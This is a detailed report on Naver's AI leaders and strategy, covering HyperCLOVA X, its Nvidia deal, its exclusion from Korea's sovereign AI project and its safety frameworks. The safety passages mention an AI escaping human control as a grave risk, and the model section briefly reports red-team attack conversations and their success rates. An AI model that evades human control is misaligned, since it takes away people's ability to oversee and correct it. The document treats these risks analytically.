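# Naver's AI leadership: Lee Hae-jin, Choi Soo-yeon, Ha Jung-woo and others

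## The people who run Naver's AI work

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's dominant search engine and a large online shopping business. Its 2025 revenue was about 12 trillion won, or roughly $9 billion. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud runs the group's data centres, sells computing and AI to companies and public bodies, and develops HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) trained with particular emphasis on Korean. Sales to outside customers are growing but still small. The enterprise segment, which centres on Naver Cloud, had revenue of 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, up 21%, according to *네이버 엔터프라이즈 부문, 2분기 매출 21%↑…AI 인프라 성장 속도* (한, 2026). The whole group's quarterly revenue is about twenty times that, so search advertising and shopping presumably pay for a good part of the AI.

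Sovereign AI means AI that a country can build, run or change by its own decision. Naver's leaders differ on how much of it must be built domestically, and the company's emphasis has changed over time. In the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team offered its work as guidance for other countries that want "sovereign LLMs" and stressed local language and norms. By September 2026, Naver Cloud was pitching sovereign AI to South Korea's armed forces as a way to keep control of their data and models, 최 reported in *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (2026).

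Naver Cloud entered the national foundation model project, a South Korean government competition to develop domestic models at the level of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government drops teams at successive evaluations, and Naver Cloud was eliminated.

Four of the five people below work at Naver. The fifth, Ha Jung-woo, left in June 2025 to run AI policy in the presidential office.

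| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Hae-jin | Founder of Naver and chairman of its board | Founded Naver in 1999; chairman again since 2025 |
| Choi Soo-yeon | Chief executive of Naver | Since 2022; now in her second term |
| Kim Yu-won | Chief executive of Naver Cloud | In post in September 2026 |
| Sung Nako (Sung Nak-ho) | Head of hyperscale AI technology, Naver Cloud | Directed the HyperCLOVA X project by April 2024; in his present post in September 2026 |
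| Ha Jung-woo | Standing vice chairman, National AI Strategy Council; former head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center | At Naver 2015 to June 2025; presidential office to April 2026; council since 31 August 2026 |

Choi still held her post in December 2026, when *Revenue rises, operating profit falls… Challenges for Choi Soo-yeon’s second term* (Byun, 2026) described the problems facing her. The latest confirmation that the others held theirs dates from August 2026 for Lee and Ha and mid-September for Kim and Sung.

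### Lee Hae-jin

Lee, born in 1967, studied computer science at Seoul National University and took a master's degree at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology institute. He worked at Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, before founding Naver, where he was chief executive for a time. In 2025 he returned as chairman of the board after about seven years away from the post.

The Korean press used to call Lee Hae-jin a recluse. He now appears in public far more often, which 정 (2026), in *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'···네이버 이해진, 경영 전면서 광폭 행보*, attributes to a judgement that Naver has only a short time to gain ground in the global AI contest. On 8 June 2026 he stood beside Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the two companies presented their partnership on AI factories, their name for very large data centres that train and run AI. Huang said he had picked Naver for its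 cloud technology, according to 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 옆 이해진..."네이버는 'AI 팩토리' 이미 준비된 회사"*. The companies also plan to develop open frontier models together and to work on "physical AI", meaning AI for robots and other machines.

Lee's influence comes from being Naver's founder and chair, not from a dominant shareholding. The largest shareholder is South Korea's National Pension Service, with 9.25%. Lee evidently also has the job of meeting partners as large as Nvidia, while Choi manages the company day to day.

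### Choi Soo-yeon

Choi, a lawyer by training, took over as chief executive in 2022 from Han Seong-sook, who had run Naver since 2017 and became South Korea's prime minister in July 2026. Choi's main AI task is to build the technology into services people already use, especially search and shopping. Fortune's short profile *Choi Soo-yeon* describes this work as central to her second term.

The best evidence of how she and Lee divide the work is an August 2026 filing in which Naver's board had to explain their bonuses. *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원⋯이해진 의장 16억원* (정, 2026) reports the board's reasons. Choi received a bonus of 1.43 billion won. The board cited 2025 revenue of 12 trillion won and operating profit of 2.2 trillion won, both exactly on target, and credited her with moving early on "on-service AI" (Naver's phrase for AI inside its own products), increasing strategic investment and reorganising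 the company. Lee received a bonus of 760 million won, for which the board cited the same financial results and his work on governance and long-term direction.

A board writes such passages to justify a payment, so they don't formally define anyone's powers, but they do fit what the two have done in public. Lee sets the direction and publicly backs the big partnerships, while Choi decides how AI enters the products and is responsible for the financial results.

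Her pay also ties her to those figures. More than 35% of it is restricted stock, and the number of shares she receives can range from nothing to double the base amount, depending on how Naver's share price performs against the other companies in the KOSPI 200 index. That gives her reason to favour AI that improves earnings fairly soon. Byun reported that revenue passed 10 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026 but operating profit fell. The lower profit leaves her less room for spending that will take years to pay off.

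### Kim Yu-won and Sung Nako

Kim runs Naver Cloud, so he is responsible for both the models and the machines they run on. On 17 September 2026 he told a security conference in Seoul that Naver Cloud had more than 100 security staff and spent over 40 billion won a year on security, and that it would spend more (방, 2026, *네이버클라우드 "보안에 연간 400억 투자...앞으로 더 늘릴 것"*). The next day he opened the company's seminar on AI for the defence ministry and the armed forces.

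Kim does not handle large foreign projects alone. He and Choi joined President Lee Jae Myung's business delegation to South America in the summer of 2026, and Naver's party met the Brazilian data-centre operators Scala and Tecto, according to 박 (2026) in *'李 순방 동행' 팀네이버, 브라질 SDC·TDC 경영진과 회동*. The parent company's chief executive probably would not have made the trip if the subsidiary could settle such deals by itself.

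Sung works on the technology. "Hyperscale" in his title is the usual Korean industry term for very large models. Before he directed the models, he worked on the infrastructure. In 2017 he was lead author of a paper on NSML, the in-house computing platform that Naver Cloud later used to train HyperCLOVA X. He also spoke at the defence seminar, where he described a simulation in which AI steers a drone. He said his staff had built it within weeks of the company entering defence work.

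Judging by their titles and what each talks about, Kim makes the decisions about customers and spending, and Sung decides how Naver Cloud builds its models. Both work one level below the parent company, whose chief executive and board control the larger budget.

### Ha Jung-woo

Ha is the only one of the five with a background in academic AI research. He earned his bachelor's degree in computer science at Seoul National University in 2004 and worked as a software engineer at Samsung SDS, Lee's former employer, from 2003 to 2006. He then returned to the university for a doctorate, which he finished in 2015 with a departmental prize for the best thesis. The dates come from a Seoul National University notice for a talk he gave in 2021.

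He joined Naver Labs, a research arm of the company, in March 2015. He was product manager for a music service, then led Clova AI Research (Clova is Naver's AI brand) from January 2017 to February 2020, and then headed the Naver AI Lab. Clova AI itself was led by Sung Kim, a computer scientist from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who was its founding head from 2017 to 2020, according to the Milken Institute's *Sung Kim*. Kim now runs Upstage, a Korean AI company he co-founded in 2020.

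By the end of his time at Naver, Ha headed both AI Innovation at Naver Cloud and the parent company's Future AI Center. SEMICON Korea's speaker biography, *Jung-Woo Ha*, describes his remit as "long-term AI research and global AI ecosystem strategy". He was already advising several government bodies before his appointment to the presidential office, which The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* covered in June 2025.

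Ha Jung-woo offered his resignation as senior presidential secretary for AI on 27 April 2026 to run for parliament (김, 2026, *하정우 AI수석, 靑 떠난다…부산 북갑 출마 임박*). After losing, he became standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Council, the body under the president that coordinates AI policy. His first day was 31 August (권, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 취임…“AI 대전환 구심점”*). His powers there are limited because the council works on medium- and long-term strategy, while the presidential office coordinates the ministries and the science ministry carries out policy, according to 장 (2026) in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*.

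### Who built HyperCLOVA X

HyperCLOVA X is the successor to HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model that Naver unveiled in May 2021, when Ha was running the AI Lab. Naver built it because the strongest models of the time had been trained mostly on English and were weaker in both the Korean language and knowledge of Korea.

The HyperCLOVA X Team trained its model on roughly equal parts Korean, other languages (mainly English), and program code. The team also built a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, to suit the way Korean attaches grammatical endings to words. On a sample of Korean web documents, it used an average of 676 pieces per document, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4's tokenizer. Using fewer pieces makes the model cheaper to run in Korean and lets it take in longer documents. The tokenizer brought no such gain in English. After this first training, the team taught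 the model to follow instructions using example answers that people had written, then adjusted it using people's rankings of its answers.

The team reported in April 2024 that the larger of the two models performed on a par with GPT-4 for people who use both Korean and English. The averages are indeed level, 67.4 against 67.1 over four tests, but they combine very different results:

| Test | Language | Larger HyperCLOVA X | GPT-4 |
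|---|---|---|---|
| HAE-RAE | Korean | 84.1 | 65.6 |
| KoBigBench | Korean | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | English | 53.5 | 64.3 |
| AGIEval | English | 53.3 | 60.0 |

Nearly all of the lead that Naver's 2024 model had over GPT-4 in Korean comes from HAE-RAE, which covers topics such as Korean history, vocabulary and general knowledge. The two models tied on KoBigBench, which Naver put together itself, and GPT-4 was clearly better in English. Both models are now long out of date.

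The team lists several hundred contributors and identifies those in leading roles. Sung was project director, Kang Min Yoo led research, and Hwaran Lee led safety. The main safety method was to have people attack the models in conversation, score the replies from 0 to 7, and write a better answer whenever no reply earned full marks. In a test with 305 attack conversations held out from training, 5.9% of the attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 7.4% against the larger one. Human raters also judged the smaller model safer than the larger one, and about as safe as GPT-4.

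Ha is also on the list, as a member of a three-person advisory board with Kyunghyun Cho and Joonsuk Park. That is hard to reconcile with how the press often describes him. For example, Han (2026) calls him "the architect behind HyperCLOVA X" in *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory*.

It is fairer to call Ha a research leader at Naver and one of the model's advisers than its architect. An architect would normally have designed the model, and Sung is documented as having directed the 2024 version. Ha's remit, long-term research and outside strategy, also fits an adviser better than a builder. There is still some case for calling him an architect, because he led AI research at Naver for years before the model existed. A contributor list records formal roles on one project, so it can miss the influence of someone who chose the research topics or argued for funding.

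Naver Cloud released *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) the month Ha left, then *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) in January 2026. Sung is among those credited with research and training on the last of these, so the model work stayed with someone who had directed it before. It is much less clear who took over the rest of Ha's job, the long-term research and the dealings with governments and foreign partners. Kim and Sung now make Naver Cloud's public case for sovereign AI, but neither has publicly taken Ha's old title.

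## Lee Hae-jin and Choi Soo-yeon on AI diversity, Naver's services and safety

### Lee's case for many AIs

Lee's main public argument about AI is that the world should not depend on one or two systems. He set it out most fully on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, when he was still Naver's global investment officer.

Lee began by saying that a search engine returns a list for users to pick from, whereas an AI usually gives a specific answer straight away, leaving them fewer options. According to NAVER's account of the speech, he thought this mattered most for children and teenagers and called it a critical element of AI safety. The Korea Times (2024) put it more bluntly, reporting that users have no choice but to accept the answer. Lee then argued that if a few AIs dominate, people will know the past only through those systems' answers, and that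 this will shape the future. He quoted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: "Who controls the past controls the future." He concluded that the world needs many models, each made with an understanding of its own region, and offered Naver's help to countries that want one.

In March 2025, shortly before returning as chairman, Lee Hae-jin told reporters it was "very sad" that the world used only one or two search engines and AIs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin*. He said Naver's mission was to contribute to the diversity of the internet. He also said Naver should work with big technology companies where there was something to work on, and that it was already discussing this with Nvidia.

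By July 2026, Lee's emphasis had shifted from culture to who controls AI. At an AI summit in San Francisco, he said that Naver did not dream of a world in which one or two groups dominate and manipulate the internet and AI. He said that every country, group and individual needs several AIs to protect diversity (정, 2026, *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자⋯새로운 도약 계기*).

Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. A model's training data and its developer's choices do affect what it tells people about Korea. GPT-4's weak score on HAE-RAE in 2024 is consistent with that, although it suggests a lack of knowledge more than manipulation. But developers can choose whether an AI gives one answer or presents competing accounts. Search engines also steer people through the way they rank results, and Naver ranks results for much of South Korea.

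Having more AIs doesn't by itself give any one person more choice. A Korean teenager who swaps an American chatbot for Naver's still gets a single answer from a company with its own interests. In Orwell's novel, the country's own ruling party rewrites the past, so the quotation's warning applies as much to a single national AI as to a foreign one. The San Francisco version addresses this better, because Lee asked there for several AIs within each country, not just one.

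### The Nvidia and Brookfield deal

In the San Francisco speech, Lee announced $10 billion of outside money for Naver. According to a joint release by NAVER (2026) and its partners, Brookfield, an asset manager that finances data centres and power, will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia will provide $1 billion. Naver will cover any remainder of the $10 billion project.

Only Nvidia's billion buys shares in Naver. Nam (2026) explains in *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* that Brookfield will set up a separate company to buy and own the data-centre equipment and chips. A new, wholly owned Naver subsidiary will pay usage fees to lease computing power from that company and will sell it to outside customers. Naver avoids a huge initial purchase but takes on continuing fees that it can pay comfortably only if it keeps finding customers.

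Nvidia completed its part of the deal on 6 November, when it paid the full 1.34 trillion won for 6,558,435 new Naver shares, which Naver scheduled to start trading on 27 November (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로*). The payment was conditional on Naver securing $9 billion of computing infrastructure. Naver met that condition, but the payment came a week later than planned (Edaily, 2026, *엔비디아 내달 6일 네이버 3대 주주로*). Nvidia's final stake is about 4.13%, though the expected figure was still 4.54% on 30 October (변, 2026, *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.54% 확보…AI 팩토리 동맹 본격화*). The companies had fixed the investment in dollars, and after the exchange rate moved, $1 billion bought about 680,000 fewer shares (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 네이버에 1조3412억원 투자 확정⋯3대 주주로, 지분 4.13% 전망*).

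Nvidia now owns slightly more of Naver than founder Lee Hae-jin does. The new shares cut Lee's stake from 4.03% to about 3.8% and moved him from third-largest shareholder to fourth. The National Pension Service and the fund manager BlackRock, which held 7.09% in August 2026, both own more than Nvidia. Lee does not seem troubled by the dilution. 정 noted that when reporters asked Lee about his shrinking stake in November 2025, in connection with another deal, he replied that the business came first and his stake second.

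The AI factory planned at Sejong, south of Seoul, is due to start with 55 megawatts of capacity in the first half of 2027. When Lee and Jensen Huang presented the plan in June 2026, it called for 100 megawatts later in 2027 and 200 in 2028, 박 reported. The July release described 200 megawatts as an expansion, but the June plan already included that figure, so the new money seems mainly to pay for the existing schedule rather than enlarge it. The partners also talk of one gigawatt, without a firm date.

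Lee's argument is about who decides what AI tells people, and Nvidia's 4% holding gives it little say over that. Naver's reliance on Nvidia as a supplier is a bigger problem. Nvidia provides the chips and platform for the data centre, the software tools behind Naver's planned agent platform, and the open Nemotron models on which Naver intends to base future versions of HyperCLOVA X. Naver would find it hard to switch suppliers quickly if Nvidia raised its prices or put other customers first, and Nvidia has announced AI factories with other Korean companies, including SK Group. The shareholding gives Nvidia an interest in Naver doing well, but it may also make Naver more reluctant to try a competitor's chips.

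The deal is therefore easier to reconcile with what Lee said in Seoul in 2024 than with what he said in San Francisco in 2026. In 2024 he wanted models that reflect different histories and cultures, and Naver can still train an Nvidia model further on Korean data and decide how it should answer. In 2026 he objected to one or two groups dominating AI, and few companies come closer to that dominance than Nvidia.

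His defence is that Naver needs help to grow. He said in San Francisco that Naver had found it difficult to apply its knowledge and operating experience on a large scale, and that the partners brought well-known names and international networks as well as capital. He is right that Naver needs capital, since ten billion dollars is about six times its operating profit for 2025, and Naver would add nothing to diversity if it were too small to develop and run competitive AI. That is a good reason to accept outside money, but a much weaker reason to rely on a single chip supplier.

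On Naver's earnings call of 12 November 2026, Choi announced a contract worth about 2 trillion won with an American company that runs AI models for customers, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화*. The finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, said the contract covered about 20 megawatts, more than a third of the opening capacity, and that Naver was in talks with more than ten other companies. The July release had described the project as "sovereign AI factory infrastructure", but the first contract will serve an American business. The income could help Naver pay for its own AI. For now, though, the contract makes Naver look more like a supplier of computing power for other companies' AI than a source of different AI.

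### Choi's plan: AI inside the services

Choi talks more about how people use AI than about who owns it. At the March 2025 shareholder meeting, where she won a second term, she promised to bring "On-Service AI" to all of Naver's services. Naver had just added AI recommendations to its shopping app, and it introduced AI Briefing in search the day after the meeting. By July 2026 it had also launched AI Shopping Agent and AI Tab, and was planning more agents for particular fields.

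Choi also uses the word "diversity", but in a different sense from Lee, who uses it to mean the number of AI systems. In a talk that Naver summarised on its website, she described an ecosystem that connects creators, sellers and users, and said search depends on that variety. She means the range of people and products that can be found through Naver, which she can pursue whether or not Naver trains the underlying model.

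Her next product is a personal agent app, which she has promised by the end of 2026. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks for their users. Choi said on the November call that the app would take care of things before the user asked and do tedious jobs for them. Naver will connect it directly to its shopping, local listings and booking services so that it can act quickly and accurately. It is less clear how much the app will do outside Naver's services at launch. 박 reported that Naver had designed it to carry out tasks on outside websites too, while 정 quoted Choi as saying that Naver would pursue links with outside services in future.

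Choi expects the app to have two advantages over competitors: Koreans already trust their Naver accounts, and Naver keeps their data in its own data centres. She also thinks it could expand abroad, since Naver already has services in Japan, the United States and Europe. Both advantages are plausible in South Korea, but neither would help much with Americans who have no Naver account.

The evidence that AI is making money is thin so far. Third-quarter revenue rose 10.7% to a record 3.47 trillion won. Revenue at the Naver platform, which includes advertising and shopping, grew 7.3%, and the company partly credited its wider efforts to earn money from AI, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원 [종합]*. But Naver did not separate the effect of AI from ordinary growth in advertising, and Choi did not say how many people use AI Briefing or AI Tab, so it is hard to tell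 whether On-Service AI is working.

IANS's *Naver Q3 operating profit down over 20 pc on AI investments* (2026) reports that operating profit fell 20.9% to 451 billion won, which Naver blamed on investment in AI, including infrastructure, content and offline data. AI investment explains only part of the fall. Infrastructure costs rose 29.1%, partly because new computing equipment for Naver's own use arrived, but marketing costs rose faster, by 32.3%, and Kim also pointed to spending on sports rights such as the World Cup. He expected the pressure on profit to ease in the fourth quarter. Revenue from the AI factory should start in the first half of 2027.

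Choi's agents pose a problem for Lee's argument. If an AI that gives one answer narrows a person's choice, an agent that picks a product and pays for it narrows that choice further. Naver also earns money from the advertising and shops its agent will choose among. Choi could address the concern by having the agent show alternatives and disclose when Naver profits from a recommendation. A user who sees three options and the reasons for them keeps the kind of choice Lee praised in search. So far, Choi has publicly stressed speed, accuracy and convenience.

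### What Naver promised on safety in 2024

Naver made most of its safety promises within six months. On 1 January 2024 it set up the Future AI Center, which reported directly to Choi and had about 100 people under Ha Jung-woo. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* described the center's job as advancing AI technology and making it safer. In May Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises announced at the Seoul summit. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the original list of 16 signatories, which includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

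The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each was to state the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

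Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, well before the deadline. The framework covers two kinds of risk (NAVER, 2024). "Loss of control" means AI systems causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and "misuse" means people using AI for harmful purposes such as making biochemical weapons.

For loss of control, Naver set a timetable. It aimed to assess frontier AI every three months, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold, and it suggested the amount of computing used in training as a measure of performance. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

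| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Hold back until safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Staff can act on the misuse half because it ends in a decision about release. The loss-of-control half is much weaker. Its three-month and sixfold triggers determine when Naver runs a test, but not what result would be bad enough to stop development, so it falls short of the promise to define intolerable risk. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap when it compared company policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Naver among the companies that say how often they will test and who is accountable, but not among the eight, including Nvidia, that set conditions for halting development.

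It is also unclear whether the quarterly tests ever applied to Naver's own models. Naver divided AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems and set no evaluation cycle for the hyperscale group. In the same document, it called its Korean language model "hyperscale". If HyperCLOVA X belonged to that group, Naver could have complied without ever testing it quarterly.

In NAVER's launch announcement, Choi said HyperCLOVA X had proved that cultural and geopolitical context affects an AI's safety as well as its performance. Her point has some merit, because prejudices and sensitive subjects differ between countries, and Naver's researchers had built Korean datasets to test for them. A model tested only in English might well pass and still repeat a Korean stereotype. But the framework's two gravest dangers depend little on culture. A recipe for a biological weapon is as dangerous in Korean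 as in English, and so is an AI that escapes human control. In Seoul, Lee similarly treated a variety of AIs as a fundamental part of safety. More variety may protect people from a uniform view of history, but it could also mean that more developers each have to handle the dangerous cases correctly.

### How the framework changed in 2026

According to Naver, it contributed in 2024 to safety tests developed by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and in July of that year joined C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for showing where digital content came from. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. On 7 July 2026 it published *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which changes the framework's subject from models to services.

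That change is sensible because Naver's products increasingly combine several models, some from other companies, and the same model can be harmless in a shopping guide but risky in a medical service. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sets rules for "high-impact" uses. Naver now considers three kinds of harm to users, the wider public and the AI service ecosystem: harm to life and physical safety, harm to economic interests, and unjust discrimination. Before launch, it assesses services in high-impact fields that could do serious harm, and it checks them again afterwards. Naver has already put AI Tab through the new review process, Lee (2026) reports in Edaily's *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*.

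What Naver left out is just as important:

| | Framework of 2024 | Framework 2.0 of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | One of two main risks | Absent |
| Biochemical weapons | Main example of misuse | Absent |
| Timing of tests | Every three months for frontier AI, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, depending on the service |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess before launch, keep evaluating afterwards |
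| Final decision | Board of directors | Board of directors |

Naver still checks whether a service meets its safety standards, so it can presumably refuse to launch one. But it no longer names a class of system that it will not deploy, and it does not say whether the quarterly tests continue. It now calls the 2024 document a "Beta" and says it built the new risk categories on that document's misuse risks, but it does not say what happened to the loss-of-control risk. Version 2.0 does less than the 2024 document to meet the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks from frontier models, but it is a better guide to the harms that Naver's present products are likely to cause.

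The timing makes the omission harder to defend. Naver had announced plans in June to develop frontier models with Nvidia. In July, Naver Cloud signed an agreement to develop military command systems (OECD, *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, 2026), but the new framework does not mention military uses. Only a short passage near the end covers agents. In it, Naver accepts that they act with some autonomy and says it will examine risks that need new definitions. It has no specific rules yet for agents that buy the wrong thing or favour Naver's own shops. Those missing rules are the most urgent gap because the app is due by the end of December.

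Song Dae-seop, rather than Choi or Lee, presented the new framework at a forum in Seoul. Song, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the challenge was now to run services safely for tens of millions of people. In September 2025, Choi joined the board of the UN Global Compact, a UN network for responsible business, where her role was expected to include responsible technology. At its meeting in September 2026, she proposed that the network use Naver's translation and office software (Jo, 2026, *Naver offers Papago, Naver Works to support UNGC network*).

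## Kim Yu-won and Sung Nako on what makes AI sovereign

In 2025 Kim Yu-won and Sung Nako argued that South Korea needs AI that a Korean company builds and runs itself, and they presented Naver Cloud as that company. In January 2026 the government ruled that Naver Cloud's model was not independent enough. The company has since continued to train its own models, but one of its executives now defines sovereignty in a way that allows foreign models.

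### The case for Naver's own models

Kim made his argument most fully in November 2025, in a keynote at DAN25, Naver's annual technology conference. According to NAVER Cloud (2025), he described sovereign AI as an ecosystem that a country creates "using one's own data and infrastructure" and that reflects its language, culture and values. Like Lee Hae-jin, he objected to a few companies monopolizing AI.

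Kim's case for Naver was that it already ran every stage, from data centres and cloud software to models and finished services. It had also announced plans for another 60,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI. Kim wanted to sell this whole package to Korean carmakers, shipbuilders and defence companies, and he called such partnerships crucial. His definition counted infrastructure as a country's own if a domestic company owned and ran it, regardless of who made the chips.

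Sung based his argument on the technology, and one of his points was that a company of Naver's size could afford to build models. When Naver Cloud released a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), Naver said training it cost about a hundredth as much as training open models of the same size. That figure covers a single training run, so it presumably leaves out the experiments and earlier models that made the run possible.

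He also argued that models need to learn from more than text. Presenting Naver Cloud's entry in the national foundation model project on 30 December 2025, he compared a language model to a brain that has read many books but has never seen, heard or touched the world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"... Naver Cloud Targets On-Site AX with "Omnimodal"*. He proposed an "omnimodal" model, which handles text, images and sound together. Such a model needs extra components to process images and audio, and Naver Cloud lost its place in the project because of them.

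### Elimination from the national project

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the first-round results on 15 January 2026. Five teams had competed: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Digital Today set out the marking scheme and the leading scores:

| Part | Points | How the ministry assessed it | Top score (LG) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | A Korean test set, 13 common international tests, and 5 tests against each team's chosen rival | 33.6 | – |
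| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside experts read technical reports and training logs | 31.6 | 28.56 |
| User review | 25 | 49 professional AI users tried the models | 25.0 | 20.76 |

Naver Cloud finished among the top four on combined points. The ministry had planned to drop only the lowest-scoring team, which was NC AI, but it also dropped Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement. Naver Cloud's score isn't public because the ministry withheld most individual results, saying it wanted to avoid harming the companies.

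The project notice required a domestic model that the team had developed itself from design through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. Models made by fine-tuning a foreign one did not qualify. The ministry assessed technical, policy and ethical independence. For technical independence, a team could use open-source designs but had to train from newly initialised weights, which are parameters that have not yet learned anything. For policy independence, it had to be able to develop and control the model at any time without outside interference. For ethical independence, it had to credit its sources and respect their licences.

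Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung gave the technical reason at the briefing, which Inven Global transcribed in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*. He said Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used an existing open model's weights "as-is" in its video and audio encoders.

### The borrowed encoder

A language model works on lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. A vision encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture into lists of the same kind, so the language model can process the picture alongside the words. An audio encoder does the same for sound.

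An encoder's design is a plan for the network, and anyone may copy a published one. Its weights hold what the network has learned from an enormous number of images. A team that copies only the design still has to train the network. Ryu objected to copying the weights, which lets a team skip that training, and called it "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

Naver Cloud's vision encoder came from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders found the link by comparing the two encoders' weights. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) put their cosine similarity at 99.51%. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and encoders trained separately from random starting weights would normally score near zero. Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud acknowledged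 using Alibaba's encoder.

One part of the official explanation is doubtful. Ryu said the problem was that Naver had left the weights frozen, with no further training. But *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* states that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training", so that it could learn Korean landmarks and read Korean script. The similarity figure fits the paper's account slightly better, since an untouched copy should score 100%. Ryu's description does fit the audio encoder in the smaller model Naver Cloud released at the same time. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, the engineers took that encoder from earlier work and kept it frozen.

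Still, Naver Cloud could not have met the rule by training the encoder further. The rule required training from scratch, and the encoder would have started with Alibaba's weights.

Naver had defended itself on engineering grounds. In early January it said it had been optimising the efficiency of the whole system and that people should judge the encoder separately from the core model (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*). The next day, The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* quoted a representative who called the encoder "a kind of tool" that Naver could swap for its own. Naver also told the ministry that it already had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the project.

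The claim about size is probably right. Naver later trained a replacement vision encoder with about 637 million parameters. If the borrowed one was similar in size, it made up about 2% of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Critics asked what would happen if Alibaba revoked the licence. Naver could presumably keep running a copy it had already downloaded, but it might lose the legal right to sell products containing it, and the ministry's policy test was about that kind of outside control. Naver offered to swap the encoder, but if it had a suitable replacement, it could have entered the competition with it. Naver did not ask the ministry beforehand whether a borrowed encoder was acceptable, and The Asia Business Daily reports that it gave its explanation after the evaluation had begun, so the ministry did not count it.

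The ministry was right to enforce the rule, because the project existed to teach Korean companies to train models themselves, but it could have written the rule more clearly. Ryu promised to make the standard more specific in later rounds and to score teams on how much of the training they had done. Under that system, Naver Cloud might have lost a few points for borrowing an encoder instead of being eliminated. The ministry invited eliminated teams to apply for a vacant slot, but Naver Cloud said it respected the decision and was not considering a second attempt.

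### Naver's own encoders and Nvidia's models

Naver Cloud backed up its claim about replacement within five months. In June 2026 it released HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small omnimodal model with a new vision encoder. NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes how engineers trained the encoder from random weights on about 30 billion samples of Korean and English images with matching text. They then connected the encoder to a temporary language model to train it to pick out small print and fine detail, and later discarded the language model. They also built an audio encoder using roughly 1,000 hours of recorded speech.

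SEED 4B is half the size of the older 8B Omni but beat it on every benchmark Naver Cloud published. So the in-house encoders did not hold the model back, though they don't explain all of the gain. Naver Cloud credits the largest improvements, in mathematics, to extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

In the same month, Naver Cloud moved closer to a foreign supplier. On 4 June Nvidia announced that Naver Cloud had joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that helps develop Nvidia's open models. Naver Cloud was the first Korean company among the coalition's twelve members. Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI develop the base model, and the others contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge. According to ZDNet Korea, Sung said the alliance would let Naver Cloud combine world-class technology with its own strengths in particular fields.

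NAVER Cloud (2026) denied that this surrendered sovereignty. It argued that a single company can hardly build a frontier model alone any more, and that HyperCLOVA X would remain a separate model, which Naver Cloud owned, controlled and had trained from scratch on its own data. The company said it would gain know-how from the coalition while contributing only source code.

The accounts that followed are harder to fit together:

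| Date (2026) | Source | Account of HyperCLOVA X |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | NAVER Cloud | Trained from scratch, separately from Nemotron |
| 25 July | Joint release with Nvidia and Brookfield | Future models "to be based on" Nemotron 3 Ultra |
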